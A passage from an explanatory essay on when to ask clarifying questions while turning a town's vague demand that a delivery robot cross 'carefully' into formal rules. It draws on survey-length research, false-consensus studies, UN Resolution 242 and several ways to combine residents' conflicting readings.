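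Across four types of task, the program matched or beat the best rival in 18 of 20 conditions, although the researchers tuned the rivals separately for each one. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on the guessing tasks, its results depended on the price:

| Cost per question | Score of the value-of-information program | Score of the best rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
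| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (asks nothing) |

When the penalty for asking a question was highest, the method would have done better by asking nothing, so it probably overestimated how much its questions would help. Its decisions depend on the model's probabilities, which were less accurate for diseases than for animals.

Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, trained a program called BACE to decide whether to ask or answer in a simulated shop. A customer mentions an item, such as a jacket, but it may be unclear which one. The program can name an item or ask about one feature, such as its brand or price. It gains 1 point for the right item, loses 1 for the wrong one, and loses 0.1 for each question, with a maximum of three questions. With two jackets left, guessing scores 0 on average, while asking a question that identifies the right jacket and then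 naming it scores 0.9.

At each turn, a language model writes one question and one answer. A second component, the chooser, tracks which items still fit the customer's replies, estimates the score each option will lead to, and picks the option with the higher estimate. Only the chooser learns by trial and error. The table shows the results for 2,483 test cases, about two-thirds of which needed no question.

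| | Average score | Right item | Questions per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, left to itself | 0.486 | 78.2% | 0.79 |
| Untrained model, told to answer at once | 0.584 | 79.2% | 0 |
| Model trained to copy ideal decisions | 0.938 | 99.0% | 0.43 |
| BACE | 0.940 | 99.2% | 0.43 |

The untrained model asked a question in 52 per cent of the clear cases and asked none in 74 per cent of the ambiguous ones. Most of its questions were offers to add an item to the cart or to help with something else. BACE did far better than the untrained model, but only slightly better than the model that copied ideal decisions. Its main advantage over the copying model was in the 48 hardest cases, where it asked the right number of questions and then named the right item 56 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for the copying model.

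The test was also easier than a real conversation. The simulated customer never gave a wrong answer, and in clear cases the program received a list with only one item, which revealed that there was nothing to ask. Over 99 per cent of BACE's decisions followed the simple rule of asking while more than one item is left. With a penalty of 0.1 per question, that rule is nearly always right, so the test hardly shows whether BACE can recognise a question that isn't worth the penalty.

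Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026), in *CLAIM*, use disagreement among models as the signal to ask. Five models answer the same request, and a program groups their answers by meaning and calculates the entropy. An entropy of 0.45 or more counts as a reason to ask. The calculation uses natural logarithms, so if one model disagrees with the other four, the entropy is

> −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.50

and a single dissenter is enough. Another model separately judges whether the request lacks essential information, and a further model decides when the two signals conflict, which happened for 52 per cent of the training examples. If a request needs clarifying, the program generates three questions with simulated answers and keeps the question that most reduces the disagreement. Yang and colleagues used about 10,000 examples produced this way to train one small model, which then decides by itself whether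 to ask.

On three test sets, the trained model correctly judged whether a request needed clarifying 81.9, 87.0 and 65.2 per cent of the time. An earlier system with roughly 120,000 training examples scored 81.3, 89.7 and 64.2 per cent, so the main gain is that *CLAIM* needs much less data. In the second test set, 88.0 per cent of requests needed clarifying, so a program that always asked would have scored higher than the model's 87.0 per cent.

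*CLAIM* also leaves out the burden of asking a question and how bad a mistake would be. It applies the same threshold to a request for gift ideas as it would to a rule about whom a robot may endanger. An engineer could use it to flag unclear demands, but she would still have to decide which ones are worth a resident's time.

### How people respond to long questionnaires

These programs assign every question the same penalty or no penalty. For people, the burden of answering a question also depends on how many they have already answered.

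Galesic and Bosnjak (2009), in *Effects of Questionnaire Length on Participation and Indicators of Response Quality*, told people that an online questionnaire would take 10, 20 or 30 minutes. According to Hanson, Aizpurua and colleagues (2025), in *Surely Shorter is Better?*, 75 per cent started the 10-minute version, 65 per cent the 20-minute version and 62 per cent the 30-minute version. Fewer people finished the longer versions, too. The researchers randomized the order of the topics, which let them compare early and late answers fairly. Answers to questions near the end were faster, shorter and more uniform than answers to those near the start.

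Galesic (2006), in *Dropouts on the Web*, studied 958 unemployed people in Croatia who had started a questionnaire with one of the same three announced lengths. The dropout rates for the three lengths were 31.8, 43.2 and 53.2 per cent. Most of those who dropped out did so early, and about 30 per cent of all respondents had left after roughly ten minutes. An engineer should therefore put her most valuable questions first.

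People who stay may still put in less effort. In 1991, the survey researcher Jon Krosnick used the term "satisficing" for giving an answer that is good enough instead of working out the best one. He attributed it to difficult questions, limited ability and low motivation. A resident on his twentieth scenario may start calling everything acceptable just to finish.

Careless answers also make a question less valuable. In the first crossing example, the question was worth 15 points when answers were 95 per cent reliable. At 90 per cent it is worth 10, and at 80 per cent it is worth nothing, because an answer of "every pedestrian" would only make the two readings equally likely. If asking subtracts 5 points, the engineer should stop once she expects reliability to fall below 85 per cent.

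Length doesn't always matter this much. Hanson and colleagues sent Austrian households a survey announced as taking either 35 or 50 minutes. The response rate was 38 per cent for the shorter version and 34 per cent for the longer one, with no significant difference in dropouts or answer quality. But both versions were long, and everybody got €5 in advance and a voucher for €10 or €25 afterwards. In *Breakoffs in an Hour-Long, Online Survey* (2023), only 17 per cent of 3,378 web questionnaires ended early. In Galesic's study, people with above-average interest in the subject were about 40 per cent less likely to drop out, while a prize draw made no significant difference. Residents who worry about the robot may be more patient than people answering a general survey.

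There is less evidence about interviews conducted by AI, beyond the finding by Li, Tamkin and colleagues that answering GPT-4's questions was no more demanding than writing. Tang, Fan and colleagues had 19 people answer an AI planner's questions in 79 sessions. When the planner proposed a wrong plan, 43 per cent of people's replies rejected it or gave a hint without stating the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7 per cent of replies from a standard simulated user.

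A resident who hears an unacceptable story may likewise just say no, and the engineer will then have to ask why. Tests with simulated users therefore probably underestimate how many questions real people will need to be asked. These studies used short sessions, so they provide little evidence about how people would treat an AI interviewer after half an hour.

### Sharing the questions among residents

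If a town has 30 scenarios to settle, each resident can judge a subset of them, as long as enough people judge each one. Survey researchers call this a matrix design. The number of people needed per scenario depends on how rare an interpretation the town wants to find.

Suppose 5 per cent of residents hold a certain reading. A randomly chosen resident doesn't hold it with probability 0.95, so the chance that none of n residents holds it is 0.95ⁿ. For a 95 per cent chance of meeting at least one holder, this must be at most 0.05:

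> n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

So 59 people per scenario are enough. If each resident judges six of the 30 scenarios, the town needs 59 × 30 / 6 = 295 residents.

That figure applies to each scenario separately. If every scenario has its own reading held by 5 per cent of residents, and the misses are independent, the chance of hearing all 30 readings is only about 22 per cent. To raise it to at least 95 per cent, the town can limit the chance of missing the reading in each scenario to 0.05/30. That takes 125 answers per scenario, which requires 625 residents.

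Wrong answers also make it hard to tell who holds the rare reading. If 5 per cent of answers are wrong, 59 people will give about 2.8 genuine answers for the rare reading and about 2.8 mistaken ones. The engineer should ask these five or six people again with a different story. If the errors are independent, someone who gives the rare answer both times has a 95 per cent probability of holding the rare reading.

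The survey must also prevent more loss than it causes. At a penalty of 5 points per answer, 59 answers add up to 295 points, almost three times the entire loss at stake in the first example. A survey of this size makes sense for a rule that could get somebody injured, but not for one about how loudly the robot beeps.

Splitting the questions among residents also makes it harder to see how answers to different questions are related. If the town assigns each resident six of 30 scenarios at random, only about 22 of 625 residents will judge both scenarios in any given pair. The town should therefore give scenarios that concern the same formula to the same people, along with any follow-up questions.

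Shorter questionnaires don't guarantee that more people will take part. Hanson and colleagues describe a test in the 2017 European Values Study in which the split and full versions had similar response rates. In another experiment, two separate 15-minute parts had a lower response rate than a single 30-minute questionnaire. A town should probably ask each resident for one short session rather than two.

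The figure of 59 assumes that the people who answer are a random sample of the town, but people do not drop out at random. In Galesic's study, those who dropped out tended to be younger, less interested and more burdened by the questions, while gender and education made no significant difference. *Hurdles to Inference*, however, reports that women were more likely to quit, and that young and less educated people were more likely to give low-effort answers. *Survey Breakoff* links quitting to education, but found that those who quit did not seem inattentive, so it may be worth trying to keep them.

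For the robot, the people who find a questionnaire tiring may include those it endangers most, such as residents with poor eyesight or parents minding toddlers. Suppose they are the 5 per cent who want it to stop for every pedestrian, and 60 per cent of them drop out, compared with 30 per cent of everyone else. Their share among those who finish is then

> (0.05 × 0.4) / (0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.7) ≈ 2.9%

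With 59 completed questionnaires, the chance of hearing from at least one of them falls from 95 per cent to 83 per cent, and the town would need 102 to bring it back to 95. If they all drop out, the town can't learn what they meant from any number of completed questionnaires. Someone would have to phone or visit a few of the people who quit and ask them the most important question first.

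## When clarification reveals disagreement

Even if every resident answers the engineer's questions, the answers may show that the residents never agreed. Suppose a hundred residents all vote to demand that the delivery robot cross the road carefully. The engineer then asks each of them what "carefully" means.

| Residents | Meaning of "carefully" | Name | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | The robot sets off only if no car is within 100 metres | Gap | G (SetsOff → ¬CarNear) |
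| 30 | It crosses at no more than 1 metre per second, so that drivers can see what it is doing | Slow | G (OnRoad → Speed ≤ 1) |
| 15 | It is off the road again within eight seconds | Quick | G (OnRoad → F≤8s ¬OnRoad) |

A robot that waits for a gap and then takes a minute to cross satisfies the gap formula but not the quick one. A robot that darts out at three metres per second in front of a van satisfies only the quick formula. The minutes of the meeting still record a unanimous decision, and everyone voted honestly.

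### Why the split comes as a surprise

People tend to assume that others use words the way they do. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, measured this with 1,799 Americans, half of whom judged animals and half politicians. Each person answered 36 questions about one target, such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. Every question came up twice, and each time the person also guessed how many people out of 100 would give the same answer.

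People repeated their own answer 88 per cent of the time, so they were not choosing at random. Results from a statistical model that grouped people who answered alike suggested that at least ten to thirty variants of a word's meaning exist in the population, even for common nouns. The chance that two randomly chosen people belonged to the same group ranged from 14 to 70 per cent for the animals and from 13 to 33 per cent for the politicians.

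Hardly anybody was aware of this. On most questions, people guessed that about two-thirds of the others would agree with them, whatever the true figure was, even when almost nobody agreed.

In the paper, average agreement between two people is 50 per cent, with 33 per cent at the bottom of the range. The lower figure is hard to interpret because it can't be a simple rate of agreement. If a share p of a large group picks one of two answers, two random members agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never below one half. Similarity is also an indirect measure of meaning, since two people who disagree about whales and penguins would still point to the same bird if asked for a finch.

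In a second experiment, researchers asked 1,000 people directly about features. Most people agreed that seals are slippery but disagreed about whether they are graceful. "Carefully" is probably more like "graceful" than "slippery". *Concept Representations in Vector Space* (Durstewitz and Buehler, 2026) cites several studies in which people's understanding of abstract words varied more than their understanding of words for things they can see and touch.

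An engineer mostly needs to know whether a rule covers a particular case. Solan, Rosenblatt and Osherson (2008) tested this kind of judgment in *False Consensus Bias in Contract Interpretation*. They gave each of 120 people queuing at a concession stand in a park one story about an insurance claim. In one story, workers fall ill after inhaling contaminated sand, and the policy has a clause about pollution. In the other, blasting for a new ski lodge damages a nearby house, and the clause is about "earth movement". Participants said whether the harm in their story was caused by what the clause named, and guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with them.

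| | Gave this answer | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Pollution: yes | 45% | 61% |
| Pollution: no | 42% | 63% |
| Pollution: can't decide | 13% | 38% |
| Earth movement: yes | 40% | 67% |
| Earth movement: no | 40% | 63% |
| Earth movement: can't decide | 20% | 37% |

In both stories, the people who said yes and the people who said no each thought they were in the majority. On average, they overestimated agreement with their own answer by 19 points in the pollution story and 24 in the earth movement story. Half of the participants read a version in which "yes" meant that the insurer had to pay, and the other half read one in which "yes" meant that it didn't. The answers hardly differed, so dislike of insurers doesn't explain the overestimates.

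Solan and colleagues also tested 64 judges, who overestimated their agreement with other judges by 26 percentage points for pollution and 15 for earth movement. In the earth movement story, the 22 judges who said no guessed that 73 per cent of judges would agree, and 71 per cent did. The seven who said yes guessed 71 per cent, but only 23 per cent agreed. Both groups guessed about 70 per cent, so the majority was probably right by luck.

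Two stories are a narrow basis, so Waldon, Brodsky and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting consensus in legal document interpretation*, repeated the test with 1,380 people and 25 insurance terms. In one case, a policy covers damage "from" strong winds, and the wind whips up waves that damage a roof. In disputed cases like this, people overestimated agreement by 15 points on average. The researchers also wrote cases they thought were clearly not covered, but only 72 per cent of participants agreed. They concluded that they had shown some of the same bias themselves. An engineer who relies on her own sense of which demands are clear is likely to overestimate agreement too.

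Knowing about the bias doesn't seem to help. In a 1993 experiment that Solan and colleagues describe, students still overestimated agreement after the researchers had warned them about it. Asking people to define their words may not be enough either. Durstewitz and Buehler collected short definitions from 125 people and used them to predict which things each person would count as examples. The predictions were right 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Part of the error may come from the way their program compares sentences, but the result is another reason to ask residents about specific cases.

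### The case for leaving the wording open

The residents' vote had some value even though they meant different things by it. Diplomats also sometimes deliberately choose wording that parties who disagree can all accept, a practice usually called constructive ambiguity.

A famous example is the UN Security Council's *Resolution 242* (1967), which the Council adopted unanimously after the war of June 1967. It calls for "withdrawal of Israel armed forces from territories occupied in the recent conflict". The English text has no "the" before "territories", which leaves at least two readings:

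> All: ∀t (Occupied(t) → Withdraw(t))
>
> Some: ∃t (Occupied(t) ∧ Withdraw(t))

The French text has "des territoires", which suggests all the territories, but the Council voted on the English version, according to Milestone Documents' *UN Security Council Resolution 242 on the Arab-Israeli Conflict*. Lynk's *Conceived in Law* describes a debate that was still going on forty years later. Some people read the resolution as requiring a complete withdrawal, others as allowing minor border changes, and others as letting Israel keep some of the land.

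Naharnet's *The Tricky UN Resolution on Middle East Peace* credits the open wording with making the unanimous vote possible. The resolution also asked the Secretary-General to send a special representative to the region. The UN Security Council's *Security Council Official Records, Twenty-Second Year, 1382nd Meeting* (1967) show that Ethiopia's representative thought all Israeli forces had to leave the occupied territories, but he considered appointing an envoy most urgent and wanted the guidelines to give the envoy some flexibility. If the Council had insisted on settling the meaning of "territories" first, it might not have sent an envoy.

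People can also agree on what to do without agreeing on why. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorised agreement. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), he observed that people in legal disputes often accept the same result, and a narrow reason for it, while disagreeing about the underlying principle. When they get stuck on an abstract question, they move to a more specific one. Sunstein considers this an important source of social stability and a way for people to show each other respect. His *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (2007) also covers agreements on abstract phrases such as "freedom of speech".

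In voting for "carefully," the residents agreed on an abstract phrase, but an engineer can do more with agreement on specific cases. All hundred residents might accept a story in which the robot waits for a gap and crosses a side street in seven seconds, one because she worries about injuries and another because he worries about traffic jams. A distinguishing scenario requires only their verdicts, so they don't have to agree on their reasons.

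A language model that silently picks one meaning prevents both kinds of agreement. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) calls this "ambiguity collapse". The model produces only one of a word's legitimate interpretations, bypassing the debate in which people would normally settle the matter. The term covers vague words as well as ambiguous ones. In 2023, for example, an Iowa school district had to remove library books that depicted "sex acts", and asked ChatGPT instead of reviewing each book. People could argue at length about whether the Bible counts, but a yes or no from ChatGPT hides that the question is open to argument.

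Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe losses at three levels. People miss the chance to think the question through and have a say in the answer. The user sees only one meaning and may mistake the model's value judgement for a neutral fact. Over time, that meaning can become the default wherever others reuse the output. If every town used the same translator, people throughout the country might come to understand "carefully" as waiting for a gap, although no town had chosen that meaning.

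The paper also warns of "coalition fracture", which happens when somebody pins down the meaning of a word whose ambiguity was holding a group together. The paper is conceptual and gives examples of these losses but does not measure how common they are. It acknowledges that a model often has to choose one interpretation to be useful.

### Someone decides anyway

Governments could accept an ambiguous resolution for decades because each could keep reading it in its own way, but a robot at the kerb has to either set off or wait. If the residents leave "carefully" undefined, the company's engineer will choose the formula, and she may choose the quick one because it makes deliveries faster. The 85 residents who meant something else couldn't object until they had watched the robot long enough to notice that it doesn't wait for gaps.

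Diplomatic ambiguity has a similar weakness, as Syria's representative pointed out before the vote on Resolution 242. He complained that the withdrawal clause set no time limit, and cited new Israeli settlements in the occupied territories as proof of how Israel interpreted withdrawal. He also objected that the Arab people of Palestine, whom he called the party directly concerned, were absent from the discussion. People still dispute his wider case, but the weakness he described exists whenever wording is open. Whoever controls events can act on their own reading, and people who had no part in the drafting have little to appeal to.

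Defenders of open wording can reply that it doesn't have to leave the decision to one person in private. Legislators leave words open for courts to interpret, and judges give public reasons that others can criticise and challenge on appeal. Gur-Arieh and colleagues want to protect procedures of this kind and object mainly to choices that nobody can see or contest, so their paper supports the critics as much as the defenders.

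The legal philosopher Seana Shiffrin argues that some uncertainty can make traffic safer. There is evidence that drivers slow down and have fewer accidents on streets with fewer signs and markings, where they have to watch each other more closely. The argument doesn't apply to the robot, because an unclear demand from the town won't make it follow its formula any more carefully.

The two sides are easier to reconcile if the town keeps the word "carefully" in its bylaw and publishes the formula as the current interpretation. A resident who sees the robot do something reckless can then argue that it broke the bylaw even though it satisfied the formula.

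Contract law could discourage silence. Solan and colleagues recommend applying an existing American rule, under which courts interpret a term against a party who knew, when making the contract, that the other side understood it differently. A company whose software had found three readings of "carefully" would know that misunderstanding was likely. If it kept this to itself, the town could hold it to the reading the residents had in mind, or to the strictest if they had several.

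### Whether to ask

A clarifying question prevents most of the losses that Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe, and they list such questions among their remedies. But it can also split a coalition. Before the engineer asked, a hundred residents supported one demand. Now the largest group has 55, and the company can argue that the town doesn't know what it wants.

However, translating an open demand into a formula for a robot fixes its meaning, whether or not anybody asks the residents what they meant. If nobody asks, the residents won't notice that a meaning has been chosen. The remaining reason to delay the question is tactical, since a town that needs unity to pass any rule at all could pass the open demand first and ask what it means afterwards. The town should then keep the robots off the roads until the formula is settled, because otherwise the company gains from every month of argument.

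A badly designed question can also hide a reading that some people meant. Suppose the program offers only the gap and slow readings, and of the 15 people who meant the quick one, ten choose gap and five choose slow. The result is 65 to 35, with no record of the third reading. The form should therefore include "none of these" and "can't decide", which 13 to 20 per cent of the lay people chose in the insurance stories.

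Adding simulated residents is an unreliable way to find missing readings. In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) had ten language models imitate large groups of people, using some questions from Marti and colleagues. None of the models matched the variety of human answers. Those models were small and are now old, but the study also found that training models to match human preferences generally reduced the variety, and newer models get such training too.

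If the engineer asks only one resident, that person's answer decides for everybody, and there is a 45 per cent chance that it differs from the majority's. Asking everyone and publishing the totals avoids this. It also corrects the residents' guesses about each other, because the 15 who meant the quick reading may well have believed that most of the town agreed with them.

### What to do with 55, 30 and 15

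One possible response is to declare that the residents never agreed and drop the demand. An English court did something like this in 1864, in a case about cotton due to arrive from Bombay on a ship called the Peerless. Two ships of that name sailed, one in October and one in December, and the price of cotton fell in between. The buyer refused the December cargo, and the court accepted that he and the seller had never made a contract. Solan and colleagues object to using this as a general solution because it always favours the party that would have had an obligation, which here is the robot company.

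The town has at least four better options, and their effects depend on the width of the road. On a road w metres wide, the slow formula makes crossing take at least w seconds, and the quick formula allows at most eight. If we ignore the robot's length and the time it needs to pick up speed, the robot can satisfy both only at speeds from w/8 to 1 metre per second. On a six-metre side street, that range is 0.75 to 1. On an eight-metre road, the only speed that works is 1 metre per second. On a nine-metre main road, the robot would need to go at least 1.125 metres per second to satisfy the quick formula, which breaks the slow one.

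| Option | Six-metre side street | Nine-metre main road |
|---|---|---|
| Majority reading | Waits for a gap, then crosses at any speed | Same |
| All three readings | Waits for a gap, then crosses in six to eight seconds | Cannot cross |
| Weighted set | Same as all three | Waits for a gap, then crosses in nine seconds or more |
| Named body | Whatever the body decides | Whatever the body decides |

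In *Interpreting a Contract*, Ben-Shahar, Strahilevitz and colleagues propose something similar for consumer contracts. They would survey people like those bound by the contract and adopt the meaning that a clear majority accepts. If no meaning clearly wins, the term counts as ambiguous. A result of 55 per cent may not be a clear majority. If the hundred residents are a random sample of a large town, the margin of error is about ten points either way.

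The result also depends on how the engineer divides up the readings. If she had offered two versions of the gap reading, one for 100 metres and one for 50, its supporters might have split 28 to 27, and the slow reading would have come first with 30. The gap formula also doesn't restrict what the robot does after it sets off, so a robot could stop in the middle of the road and still satisfy it.

Where the robot can satisfy all three readings, no group has to give up what it meant, and the residents don't need to agree on a definition of "carefully". This works on roads up to eight metres wide, although deliveries will be slower and the robot may wait a long time for a gap. But it doesn't guarantee safety. A car doing 30 miles per hour covers 100 metres in about 7.5 seconds, so on an eight-metre road, a car that was just out of range when the robot set off could reach it before it got across.

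Together, the three formulas amount to a ban on crossing the main road. None of them requires the robot to cross, so a robot that stays on its side satisfies all three, and the verifier will accept it. If the town also requires parcels to reach the other side, no robot can meet all its demands. None of the hundred residents asked for a ban, so the engineer should check for one before announcing that the proof succeeded.

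The engineer can give the formulas weights of 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15 and have the robot minimise the total weight of those it breaks. On the main road, crossing in a gap at 1 metre per second breaks only the quick formula and scores 0.15, while crossing at 1.2 metres per second breaks only the slow one and scores 0.30. The robot chooses the slower crossing, so the same 15 people lose every time. Once it has broken the quick formula, taking ninety seconds scores the same as taking nine, so it has no reason to hurry. Measuring how badly the robot breaks each formula, as in the rulebooks for self-driving cars, would fix that.

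The weights of 55, 30 and 15 represent the disagreement that remains after asking the residents. Unlike the probabilities that the engineers gave the contact and escape formulas, they don't express uncertainty about what the residents meant. When the robot scores 0.15, it is certain to break the rule that 15 people wanted, so the score is not a 15 per cent chance of having misunderstood the town.

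A named body, like the panel for unforeseen cases, could hear all three groups, decide what "carefully" requires and publish its reasons. Unlike a formula, it could consider solutions that were not among the readings. It could allow 1.5 metres per second on wide roads, which would get the robot across the main road in six seconds. It could also ask for a traffic island, which would split the nine metres of road into two crossings of 4.5 metres or less and let the robot satisfy all three formulas. But the ruling would take time and depend on who the panel's members were.

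The town could choose different options for different roads. It could require all three readings on roads up to eight metres wide and leave wider roads to the panel. Robots would stay off the wider roads until the panel had ruled. People across the main road would get no deliveries in the meantime, so the company would have a reason to want a decision soon.
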